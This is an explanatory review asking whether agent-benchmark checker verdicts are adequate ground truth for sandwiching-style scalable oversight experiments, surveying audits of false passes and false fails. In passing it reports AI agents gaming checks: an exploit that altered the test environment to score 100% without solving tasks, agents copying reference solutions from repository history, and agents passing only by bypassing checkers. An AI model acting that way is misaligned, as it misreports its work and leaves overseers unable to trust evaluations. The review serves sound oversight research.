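# Are Benchmark Checker Verdicts Adequate Ground Truth for Sandwiching-Style Oversight Experiments?

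## What is a sandwiching experiment, and why does it need a trusted answer?

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people or AI models can supervise the work of an AI system that is more capable than they are at some task. The name comes from the system's position between a weaker group, who do the supervising, and a stronger group, who know enough to tell afterwards whether the supervision worked. Researchers use the design to study scalable oversight, the problem of giving reliable feedback to AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully judge.

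Developers commonly train AI systems by having people rate their outputs and training the systems to produce outputs that get high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Once they cannot, they may give high ratings to work that only looks good. And if nobody can judge the work, nobody can tell whether a new way of supervising the system has succeeded. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using a task on which somebody can judge the work, but not involving that person until the end.

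### From a proposal to a first experiment

The idea comes from Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Its running example is GPT-3, a language model that had been trained on a great deal of medical text but tended to imitate a random internet user when prompted. The model seemed to contain medical knowledge, and Cotra wanted to know how people who knew less could draw it out. The essay proposes choosing a model whose ability is between those of a less capable and a more capable group of people, then finding a way for the less capable group to reproduce the other group's judgements. For instance, software engineers train a coding model with their own demonstrations and feedback, and people who cannot code then try to match the result by some other process.

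Cotra said the task should be "fuzzy", meaning that no simple algorithm supplies an adequate training signal. The board game Go did not qualify, because wins and losses are enough to train a Go program even when no human understands its moves. In the discussion under the essay, Cotra also endorsed a reader's requirement that no data from the experts enter the training process.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned this into a protocol with three parties. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but lack some skill or knowledge it requires. The model has most of that skill, but does clearly worse than the experts when simply asked to do the task. The experts can judge the work reliably and make a good-faith effort to do so.

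A sandwiching experiment runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try different ways to get reliable work out of the model until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then compare the outcome with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. The outer loop repeats this process with revised oversight techniques until the researchers can judge whether any technique of the type under study is sufficient and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be. Bowman and colleagues hope for techniques that let the inner loop succeed on the first attempt without outside correction, because no expert could check a system that outperforms every expert.

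Bowman and colleagues' own experiment was simpler than the protocol. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and no experts took part. The researchers instead marked answers against the answer keys of two existing datasets, MMLU and QuALITY, a simplification they call "Labels in Place of Experts". MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams, many of them on specialised subjects. QuALITY consists of reading-comprehension questions about stories of some 5,000 words. Participants were weak overseers on QuALITY because they had five minutes, and reading such a story takes 15 to 30.

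The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each of the two tasks. The analysis left out one person from each group because they scored 84% and 89% without help, beating the model's best result, and sandwiching requires a model that outperforms unaided participants. The other eight answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and a different 100 without it.

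| Accuracy in Bowman and colleagues' experiment (%) | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tasks, people using the model scored higher than people alone or the model alone. The figures in the bottom row come from earlier literature, and the MMLU figure is only a guess at what a committee of experts would score.

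The experiment also shows why the answer key was necessary. Access to the model raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. On the MMLU questions where their combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scoring allowed, the vote was right 81% of the time. Because confidence was equally high for the right and wrong answers in this group, identifying the wrong ones required the answer key. Participants saw the correct answer after submitting each of their own, which departs from the sandwiching protocol. Bowman and colleagues list this departure among the limitations of their results.

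### How much of the gain was oversight?

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the transcripts of participants' conversations with the model, and their findings complicate the result. On MMLU, participants took an average of 4.5 turns before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best on questions where they did not consult the model. If people had improved on the model by cross-examining it, longer conversations might instead have gone with better answers. On QuALITY, conversation length made no significant difference.

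Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the MMLU gain may come from participants answering when they know the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a participant knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, scoring 55%. Suppose also that the model is right 60% of the time, both on the questions the participant knows and on the others. If the participant copies the model's answer whenever in doubt, they score 76%, higher than either alone, without examining any of the model's claims. The turn counts show that the headline gain is compatible with very little scrutiny, but they don't prove that participants used this strategy, since hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. The strategy explains little on QuALITY, because people who had not read the story knew few answers to begin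 with.

Deferring to the model stops working as oversight as models improve, because the overseer knows more than the model on fewer questions and accepts the errors that remain. In the main experiment that Recchia and colleagues ran themselves, 106 people judged answers from a version of GPT-4 to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Their confidence in the model's answer went up after the research even when the answer was wrong.

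*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme, imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. On a small sample of school mathematics problems, a 2024 model chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything would have scored over 90% without any oversight. High accuracy is therefore little evidence that oversight works unless the test includes cases where the model is wrong and a trusting judge would miss it.

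A recent example is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), in which weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, with or without a second strong model acting as critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges endorsed fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues avoided plain accuracy as their main measure because it rewards a judge that defaults to one verdict.

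### When the work is an agent's episode

Bowman and colleagues' participants answered questions with four possible answers. In much of the work that now needs overseeing, an AI agent instead operates a computer for dozens or hundreds of steps, clicking, typing, editing files and running code. An episode is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, including the record of its actions and the final result. An overseer has to say whether the agent did what the instruction asked.

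Benchmarks for agents already come with a checker that answers this question: a program, a test suite or an automatic judge that marks each episode as a pass or a fail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how checkers vary in what they inspect. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, runs scripts over the final state of a virtual machine. WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, checks the agent's answer, the web address and the page's content. WorkArena checks particular records and fields in the business software ServiceNow.

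A checker can be wrong in two ways. It gives a false pass when it marks an episode as a success although the agent did not do the task. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot simulator task where the instruction is to shake a bottle, but the checker reports success once the robot has lifted the bottle 3 cm off the table, even without shaking it. A checker gives a false fail when it marks an episode as a failure although the agent did the task. In a WebArena episode that Dong and colleagues examined, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts about books recommend a single book. It correctly listed all five, and the checker failed it.

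Both errors come from how people build checkers. A developer writes down conditions that should hold when the task is complete, then tries them on a demonstration by an expert or a scripted stand-in. According to Song and colleagues, this shows that the checker accepts one way of doing the task. It does not show how the checker handles an agent that stops halfway or reaches the goal by a route the developer did not foresee. Half-finished work passes if there are too few conditions, and good work fails if there are too many. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 checklist, likewise notes that poorly constructed software tests produce errors in both directions.

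A checker is harder to verify than the answer key of a multiple-choice exam. Someone can proofread the key to 100 questions once, and it then holds for any participant or model, because each question has only four possible answers. A checker has to be right about every final state an agent might produce. Its errors therefore depend partly on the agent, and an agent that behaves differently from earlier ones can expose errors nobody has seen.

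Checker verdicts are still attractive because they cost almost nothing, a scripted check always gives the same verdict for the same final state, and thousands of public episodes already include them. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark that uses a language model as its checker, eight agents attempted 480 tasks eight times each, producing 30,720 episodes and about 125,000 separate grades. At ten minutes a grade, experts would need about 20,000 hours to do the same grading. The benchmark's developers collected 747 expert labels to validate the checker.

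An experimenter who scores overseers against such verdicts uses the checker in place of the expert. The reference label is the verdict that counts as true when overseers are scored, whoever or whatever produced it. Experts supply it in Cotra's proposal, and an answer key supplies it in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. An overseer's measured accuracy is how often the overseer agrees with the reference label. This equals how often the overseer is right only if the reference label is also right.

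Substitutions of this kind are already common. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) used the sandwiching protocol to test whether non-experts could steer a model towards a professional specification for a website. In their large-scale runs, a language model with a rubric replaced the expert who would score the results, and another language model played the non-expert. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *AJ-Bench*, a test for automatic judges built partly from public episodes on OSWorld and on MCPMark, a benchmark of file and database tasks. They started with the verdicts of those benchmarks' scripts. They then inspected the OSWorld episodes one by one, reasoning that scripts cannot capture every detail and edge case, and also checked the MCPMark labels manually.

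Using a checker is also in tension with Cotra's condition that the task be fuzzy. If a program could mark every episode correctly, a developer could train the agent on its verdicts and would not need overseers. An experimenter can fairly reply that the overseers never see the verdicts, so they face the same difficulty as they would on a task with no checker, and methods that help them in the experiment may also help on such a task. But that reply depends on the verdicts being correct, and a correct checker is harder to write the closer a task is to the fuzzy work that motivated sandwiching.

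### Why easy episodes carry little information

An experiment compares arms, which are conditions such as overseers with an AI assistant and overseers without one. If the agent crashed on the first screen or finished a two-step task without incident, nearly every overseer will judge the episode correctly with or without help, so every arm scores near 100% on such episodes. If unaided overseers are right 98% of the time, an assistant can add at most two percentage points.

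Researchers see the same effect when they compare agents. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on shortening benchmarks, which starts from the observation that tasks solved by almost all agents, or by almost none, give little information about how the agents rank. Tasks of medium difficulty separate them better. The idea comes from item response theory, the statistics of exam design. In its simplest model, a question that a person answers correctly with probability *p* carries information *p*(1 − *p*) about that person's ability. This is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.02 at *p* = 0.98, so one question of medium difficulty gives as much information as roughly thirteen easy ones.

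In an oversight experiment, what matters is how hard the episode is to judge, which need not match how hard the task is. An agent may fail a very hard task in a way that anyone can see, or complete a routine one except for a single wrong cell in a spreadsheet. Experimenters deliberately look for episodes that a careless or trusting overseer misjudges and a well-supported one judges correctly, because these are the informative ones. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks, found most of them either saturated or noisily labelled, and chose the hardest they could find whose answers a program could verify.

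A hypothetical experiment shows how this concentration affects the reference labels. Suppose it has 200 episodes. On 160 easy ones, aided and unaided overseers are both right 98% of the time. On the 40 hard ones, unaided overseers are right 55% of the time and aided overseers 75%. Overall, unaided overseers score 89.4% and aided overseers 93.4%, and the four-point difference comes entirely from the hard episodes. Now suppose the checker is wrong on ten of the 200 episodes, a 5% error rate that most people would accept. If the errors are spread evenly, two of them fall on hard episodes. If all ten fall on hard episodes, a quarter of the labels there are wrong, even though the overall error rate is still 5%.

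The second case is a concern because the features that make an episode hard to judge, such as an unusual route, an ambiguous instruction or a nearly complete result, look much like the circumstances that a checker's author did not foresee. No published sandwiching experiment appears to have measured its own checker's errors, so the evidence has to come from audits of agent benchmarks, studies of judges and statistics. The argument to test against this evidence is that a low average error rate gives no reassurance if checkers fail on the episodes that separate good oversight from bad.

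## How often are checker verdicts wrong?

In published audits, the share of wrong verdicts ranges from about 1% to about a third. Checkers do differ that much in quality, but auditors also use different denominators, and a reader who confuses them can misjudge a checker's error rate by a factor of ten.

### Shares of tasks, of verdicts and of passes

An auditor can report the share of tasks that have a defective checker, the share of all verdicts that are wrong, or the share of passes (or of fails) that are wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the checkers for ten of them accept half-finished work. An agent attempts each task once. It completes six tasks, leaves two of the ten half-finished, and makes no progress on the rest, so the checkers pass eight attempts. Then 10% of tasks have a defective checker, 2% of verdicts are wrong, 25% of passes are wrong, and no fails are wrong.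 If a better agent completes 76 tasks and leaves the same two half-finished, the first two figures stay the same, but only 2.6% of passes are wrong.

The choice matters for an oversight experiment because experimenters often balance passes and fails so that an overseer cannot do well by always giving the same verdict. If an experimenter combines the first agent's eight passes with eight of its fails, two of the 16 reference labels (12.5%) are wrong, although only 2% of the checkers' original verdicts were wrong.

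Real audits show the same spread. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a reported fault in a Python project and a test suite decides whether the repair works. They had a language model write extra tests, then inspected by hand the cases where an agent's repair and the reference repair behaved differently. The original tests were too weak on 26 tasks (5.2%). Agents' repairs had passed 584 times on those tasks, and 92 of these passes (15.7%) were wrong. The program that reads the test logs had also recorded tests incorrectly on 271 tasks (54.2%), but this produced only 79 false passes. Allowing for overlap, Yu and colleagues found 169 false passes in all. The leaderboard ranked 45 agents, so there were roughly 22,500 verdicts, and less than 1% of them are known false passes. These counts are minimums, because the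 method finds only the defects that the extra tests expose.

Studies of automatic judges often use yet another denominator, the number of truly failed episodes. Their "false positive rate" is the share of those episodes that the judge passed. For the first agent in the hypothetical benchmark, this is 2 of 94, or about 2%, even though a quarter of the agent's passes are wrong.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used their own, more elaborate automatic judge to rescore episodes from WebVoyager, a benchmark of website tasks that uses a language model as its checker. Taking their judge as correct, the checker's false positive rate (the share of failed episodes it passed) was 60% for a small agent, Fara-7B, and 72% for an agent built on GPT-5. But the success rates in the same comparison imply that about half of Fara-7B's passes were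 wrong, against about 23% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's share was lower because it failed less often, so there were fewer failures to pass by mistake and more real successes.

### An audit of 150 failed episodes

The July 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues is the most direct evidence on computer-use checkers. It covers 150 public episodes that checkers had marked as failures. The episodes come from OSWorld, WebArena, WorkArena, VisualWebArena (whose tasks depend on images) and AssistantBench (whose questions require searching the open web).

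Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately examined the actions, reasoning and screenshots of every episode. Each decided whether the agent had really failed, the checker had wrongly rejected a success, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear. For episodes it judged to be real failures, the model also categorized the cause. The models differed on the verdict or the category for 74 episodes. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 and a random 30 of the 76 episodes on which the models agreed. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's. The final label was the one both groups chose, or the majority vote where they differed. The other 46 episodes kept the models' shared label.

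By these labels, 15.3% of the fails were wrong (95% confidence interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). False fails made up 10.7% of the sample and broken tasks 4.7%. Another 3.3% remained unclear.

| Benchmark | Fails audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0 |
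| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3 |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same percentage for different reasons. On WebArena, the checker rejected acceptable answers. On AssistantBench, agents ran into search engines that didn't work and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. These obstacles should not lower an agent's benchmark score, but an overseer asked whether the agent did the task would correctly say no, agreeing with the checker. So when checker verdicts serve as reference labels, 10.7% is closer to the relevant figure than 15.3%.

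The samples for single benchmarks are small. Five wrong fails out of 23 on WebArena are consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 42%, by the interval method that Dong and colleagues use for their overall figure. By the same method, none out of 24 on WorkArena is consistent with any rate up to about 14%, so the audit doesn't show that WorkArena's checkers make no mistakes. The benchmarks probably do differ, though, since WorkArena's checkers look up particular database records while WebArena's often have to match free text.

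The confidence interval also leaves out uncertainty about the labels. On the 104 episodes that people reviewed, Claude judged 7.7% of the fails wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other human group judged 20.2% wrong. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of these episodes. This set is harder than average because it includes every episode on which the two models differed. Most of those differences were about why the agent had failed, though, and the models agreed on the verdict itself for 92.7% of all 150 episodes.

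The number of false fails a reviewer found also depended on the evidence it was given. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5's count fell from 14 to 8 and Claude's from 10 to 6. An audit that uses only text logs may therefore miss a large part of a checker's errors.

The audit sampled only recorded failures, so it cannot detect false passes. Its 15.3% is a share of those failures, so it does not apply to an experiment's passes or to its labels as a whole.

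### Evidence on passes

Of the 150 episodes, 93 came from a larger collection, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), in which people had labelled passes as well. Six experts labelled its 1,302 web episodes. By their labels, 16.2% of the passes given by the benchmarks' own checkers were wrong. The share was 21% on WebArena and zero on WorkArena. The checkers were much worse at identifying successes, passing only 55.9% of the episodes that the experts counted as successful.

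*An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that checkers accepted 53.8% of successful episodes on WebArena and 91.9% on WorkArena. WebArena's checkers therefore rejected about 46% of successful episodes, while Dong and colleagues found that 21.7% of its fail verdicts were wrong. These figures can both be right because the first is a share of successful episodes and the second is a share of fail verdicts. If agents really completed about 36% of the tasks, both would follow from the same set of errors. WorkArena's checkers rejected about 8% of successful episodes, so the result of 0 errors in 24 is partly due to luck or to a shortage of successes among the episodes.

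These rates depend on what the experts counted as success. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 episodes that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled successful, and rejected eight under their own guidelines. Those guidelines are meant to reflect whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They allow a price rounded from $5.95 to $6, but not an unrequested warranty in the shopping basket. If the stricter reading is right, the original labels undercount the checkers' false passes.

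Two other audits report errors as a share of all verdicts. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built an automatic verifier that inspects the evidence from an episode step by step, and ran it on 814 episodes from OSWorld, WebArena and AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The verifier disagreed with the benchmark's verdict on 81 episodes. A model from a different family then judged those 81 without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the verifier on 51 and with the benchmark on 20, and left 10 undecided.

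That makes 6.3% of the 814 verdicts probably wrong. The true rate could be higher, because the audit never re-examined episodes where the verifier agreed with the benchmark or gave no decision. It could also be lower, because the model that judged those 51 verdicts wrong could itself be mistaken. A second model, judging under the same conditions, agreed with the verifier on only two-thirds of the episodes it decided.

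The other audit, reported in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), covers long tasks from a benchmark of physics research. The benchmark's developers had reviewers compare contributors' reports of failures with the agents' records and output files, and found that nine of 168 episodes (5.4%) were wrongly marked as fails. The share among fails must be higher, because some episodes passed.

### Two audits of the same coding benchmark

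In May 2026 the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks, and a comparison of its checkers with those of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark maintained by Scale AI. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task, for about 900 episodes per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each code change really solved the problem.

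On SWE-Bench Pro, the judge found 8.5% false passes and 24% false fails. On DeepSWE it found 0.3% and 1.1%.

The 24% and the other error figure must both be shares of all reviewed episodes, because they add up to about 32%, which VentureBeat gives as the overall error rate. VentureBeat's description of the 24%, as how often the checkers rejected correct implementations, makes it sound like a share of correct solutions. That share would be 37% if, for illustration, SWE-Bench Pro's checkers passed half of the episodes, and 17% of the passes and 48% of the fails would be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* separately estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, which is close to the 32% but is a share of tasks, not episodes.

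How the tests were written plausibly explains the large difference. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from past changes to public software and reuses the tests that came with each change. Those tests can depend on details of the original code that are not in the instruction. In one case, the original change had reorganised a private helper function. An agent solved the task correctly by putting the same logic directly where it was needed, but failed because the tests imported a name that existed only in the original version. Datacurve instead wrote DeepSWE's tests by hand to accept any code that follows the instruction.

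Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result because it built the benchmark that did better, but it published the tasks, episodes and evaluation software, so others can check its work. No human reviewers decided the labels, which is a greater weakness. A model that misses the same faults as a test suite will accept the same incomplete code and so report few errors in the suite's verdicts.

Some episodes are also hard to classify. SWE-Bench Pro left each project's full history, including the reference solution, in the agent's working environment. In more than 12% of the reviewed episodes from each of two Claude models, the agent looked up that solution and copied it. The copied code does what the instruction asks, so a pass is correct about whether the code works, but it is misleading if the overseer has to judge whether the agent solved the problem itself.

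In *Veritas*, a November 2026 audit, Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested DeepSWE's checkers on deliberately incomplete fixes rather than on agents' own mistakes. They took the reference fix for each task, removed one block of changed code at a time, and ran the tests on what was left. They excluded seven tasks on which the full reference fix did not reliably earn full marks in their setup. On 36 of the remaining 106 tasks, at least one incomplete fix still received full marks.

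This is 34% of tasks, in a benchmark whose checkers Zhang and colleagues call the strongest official ones they examined. The figure assumes that every block in a reference fix is needed. When they removed single lines instead, the checkers gave full marks to a shortened fix on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the removed line was only a comment or documentation. They therefore reported only the result for whole blocks.

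Datacurve's 0.3% and the 34% can both be right, because a checker can have a defect that ordinary episodes rarely trigger. A false pass occurs only when an agent omits the part that the tests overlook and gets everything else right. If this happened in one of every hundred attempts at the 36 tasks, about 0.3% of all verdicts would be false passes. Datacurve's sample is consistent with that rate. About ten of its 30 tasks would be expected to have such a defect, and they would account for about 300 of its 900 episodes. A rate of 0.3% is about three false passes among the 900, which would be one per hundred episodes on the defective tasks.

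Real agents do produce partial fixes. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that when an instruction asked for two parallel behaviours, Claude models often implemented only one. DeepSWE's tests may catch nearly all such omissions, or they may miss some that the language model judging the episodes also missed. People could find out by reviewing the passes on the 36 tasks with known gaps.

The defect rate and the error rate are useful for different oversight experiments. If the experimenter uses a random sample of ordinary episodes, Datacurve's figure is the better guide to how many labels will be wrong. If the experimenter looks for nearly correct work that a trusting overseer would accept, or builds such episodes by removing parts of good solutions, the 36 tasks matter much more, because a checker that makes almost no errors on ordinary episodes could still mislabel many of these.

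Zhang and colleagues found defects in every other benchmark they audited:

- In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service conversations, 33 of 146 tasks accepted work that was wrong in a single step or detail. On another 23, an agent that did nothing received full marks.
- In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work, 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. One checker gave full marks to a data-processing job that had assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".
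- In MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use that relies on a language model as its checker, the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks when the same answer was scored twice.
- In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, six of 66 tasks accepted a result that the researchers had damaged.

These benchmarks shouldn't be ranked by their share of defective tasks, because Zhang and colleagues searched some of them harder than others. For Agents' Last Exam, an AI model read each checker's source code and wrote test cases aimed at its weak points. For Terminal-Bench, the researchers applied the same few kinds of damage to every task, such as multiplying a number by 1.1 or cutting off the end of a file. A low share can therefore mean either a good checker or a less thorough search. Most of the test cases were also constructed, so none of these shares measures how often agents' own episodes would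 have received a wrong verdict.

### Why a published rate does not carry over

The same checker can make more mistakes on one agent than on another. Rosset and colleagues also rescored episodes from Online-Mind2Web, another web benchmark whose checker is an automatic judge. Of the episodes their own judge marked as failures, the benchmark's checker had passed 23% of Fara-7B's and 49% of GPT-5's. This may be because a stronger agent's failures look more like successes.

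The share of fail verdicts that are wrong rises as agents complete more tasks, even if the checker's error rates stay the same. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of completed tasks and never accepts an uncompleted one. Then 2.4% of its fail verdicts are wrong for an agent that completes 20% of tasks, and 29% are wrong for an agent that completes 80%. The web episodes that Dong and colleagues audited came from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that generation. Current agents complete far more of these tasks, so a larger share of their recorded failures may be wrong.

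An agent that looks for weaknesses in the checker can push the error rate much higher. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could alter. The error rates from ordinary agents' many thousands of attempts at the same tasks would not have predicted this.

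An error rate from one audit therefore can't be assumed to apply to a new experiment. The rate depends on the checker, the agents and how the episodes were chosen, and changing any of these can change it severalfold. To estimate how many reference labels are wrong, an experimenter has to check some of the episodes the overseers will judge, and count errors among passes and fails separately.

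## Do the errors fall on ambiguous, hard and unusual episodes?

Many of the errors fall on such episodes, but not all, and the case is stronger for ambiguous and unusual episodes than for hard ones. An episode is ambiguous if its instruction allows several reasonable readings, hard if agents seldom pass the task, and unusual if the agent takes a route or reaches an end state that the checker's author did not foresee. One episode can be all three, since a vague instruction lowers the pass rate and leads agents to unexpected results, but each property needs separate evidence. An episode is informative in a sandwiching experiment when it is hard to judge, which is distinct from all three properties.

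### Ambiguous instructions

The oldest and most useful evidence on ambiguity comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Three software developers from a pool of 93 rated each of 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench, the larger collection behind the Verified set. They scored from 0 to 3 how underspecified the instruction was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and treated a 2 or 3 as disqualifying. By that standard, 38.3% of tasks had an underspecified instruction and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. These and a few other faults disqualified 68.3% of tasks.

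The three percentages imply that the two faults tend to occur in the same tasks. If no more than 68.3% of tasks had at least one of the faults, at least 31.1% had both (38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3). So the tests might reject correct work on at least 81% of the tasks with underspecified instructions, but on at most 49% of the others.

Part of this link is a matter of definition, because a reviewer could call the same flaw a vague instruction or an unfair test. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the instruction reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. To pass, a solution had to issue a warning in the exact words that the library's developers had chosen in a later discussion, which the agent could not see. The percentages are also high because one of the three developers reviewing a task was enough to disqualify it, and OpenAI thought this filter was probably too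 strict. Still, the agents' failures cannot explain the link, because the developers reviewed a random sample of tasks rather than selecting ones that agents had failed.

A smaller, more recent sample supports the same conclusion. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of why agents fail at automatically checked tasks, includes a manual review of 20 tasks drawn at random. One had a wrong expected answer, and five others had a format rule that the instruction left open, such as the spacing around separators or the order of the fields. An agent could therefore produce the right content and still fail because of its formatting. With only 20 tasks, finding six with either problem is consistent with a true share of about 15% to 52%.

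Agents' work sometimes reveals an ambiguity in the task. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild old software, recommends investigating the benchmark when separately written programs agree with each other but not with the reference answer. The requirements may have left some quantity undefined. Such agreement doesn't prove that the checker is wrong, because similar models can make the same mistake.

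### Tasks that agents seldom pass

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports material faults in 82 of 138 hard tasks (59.4%). OpenAI's o3 model had not solved these tasks consistently when run 64 times on each of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 separately, and another team verified any problem they reported.

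The tests for 35.5% of the audited tasks were too narrow because they depended on details of one particular solution. The tests for another 18.8% were too wide because they checked for behaviour the instruction didn't mention. A further 5.1% of the tasks had other faults. One task with wide tests came from a code change that fixed three problems in the mathematics library SymPy. The instruction described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

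A task from the code-analysis tool pylint has the same fault as the SWE-Bench Pro task whose tests imported a name found only in the original solution. The instruction concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. Pyreverse ignored type hints, which record what kind of value a variable holds, and the person reporting the problem wanted the diagram to show the type next to the variable's name. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports at the start. The instruction doesn't mention that name, and if a solution has no function with that name, the tests stop before checking any diagrams.

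In a sandwiching experiment, an overseer who ran the agent's code, saw correct diagrams and approved the work would have that correct judgment scored as an error.

The audit does not show that such faults are more common on hard tasks, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. A more basic problem is that a checker that rejects correct work lowers the pass rate, which makes its task look hard. An audit of seldom-passed tasks will therefore find many bad checkers even if the faults are unrelated to difficulty.

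A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Let *d* be the share of all tasks whose checkers reject correct work, and *h* the share that the agent could not solve consistently even with a perfect checker. Suppose the two are unrelated, and every such fault prevents consistent passes. The agent then falls short on a share *d* + *h* − *dh* of all tasks, and the share of those with a faulty checker is

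*d* / (*d* + *h* − *dh*).

If the benchmark has no faulty tasks beyond these 82, *d* is 16.4%. With *h* at 13.4%, the agent fails 27.6% of tasks, and 59.4% of those have a faulty checker. These figures match OpenAI's exactly, so its result is what one would expect if the faults were scattered at random. The share of failed tasks with a faulty checker also grows as agents improve. If *h* fell to 5%, that share would be about 80%.

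The model is a simplification, because an agent can sometimes pass a faulty checker. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the instruction did not clearly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Two agents could therefore fix the same problem equally well and receive opposite verdicts because only one had memorised the name.

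If an experimenter picks hard tasks by their low pass rate, the labels are unreliable whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects what to do about them. If the errors are concentrated in these tasks because difficulty is measured by pass rate, tasks that are hard by some other measure need not have worse checkers than the rest.

OpenAI's 2024 sample has such a measure, because the developers who reviewed the tasks estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer, assuming the task was sound. They put 22.2% of the tasks, or about 377, at an hour or more. OpenAI kept as many of these long tasks as it could for the Verified set, which has 45 of them, so about 12% passed the screening. About 539 tasks passed overall, including roughly 494 of the 1,322 shorter ones, or 37%. The developers therefore found disqualifying faults in about 88% of long tasks and 63% of short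 ones.

Some of the link between difficulty and faulty tasks is therefore real, but it may be smaller than these figures suggest, since a long task gives reviewers more to object to and a confusing description can make a fix look longer. Choosing easy tasks would not avoid the problem, because a majority of the short tasks also had faults. Removing the faulty tasks raised agents' pass rates within each difficulty level, most clearly in the two easiest, where OpenAI had the most data.

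Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) report a lower figure for hard tasks in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* They audited 125 command-line tasks from the development record of Terminal-Bench 3 that no agent had honestly passed. On 14 tasks, the task author's reference solution failed. On another eight, technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures, and on four, agents could pass only by bypassing the checker. For 21 more, the records did not show whether the task was solvable. The other 78 passed every check, although 53 of them had only one recorded run of the reference solution.

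Most of the 47 task exclusions are not evidence of wrong reference labels. On one excluded task, all 18 attempts ended in a technical breakdown before the agent had done any real work, so the fail labels are correct. False fails are most likely on the 14 tasks whose reference solutions fail, which make up 11% of all tasks.

This does not contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, because running the reference solution cannot reveal narrow tests. The reference fix for the pylint task contains `get_annotation`, so it passes. Any of the 78 surviving tasks could also have narrow tests. The same limitation applies to *ProbeAgent*, where the reference solutions passed on all nine audited tasks that every agent had failed.

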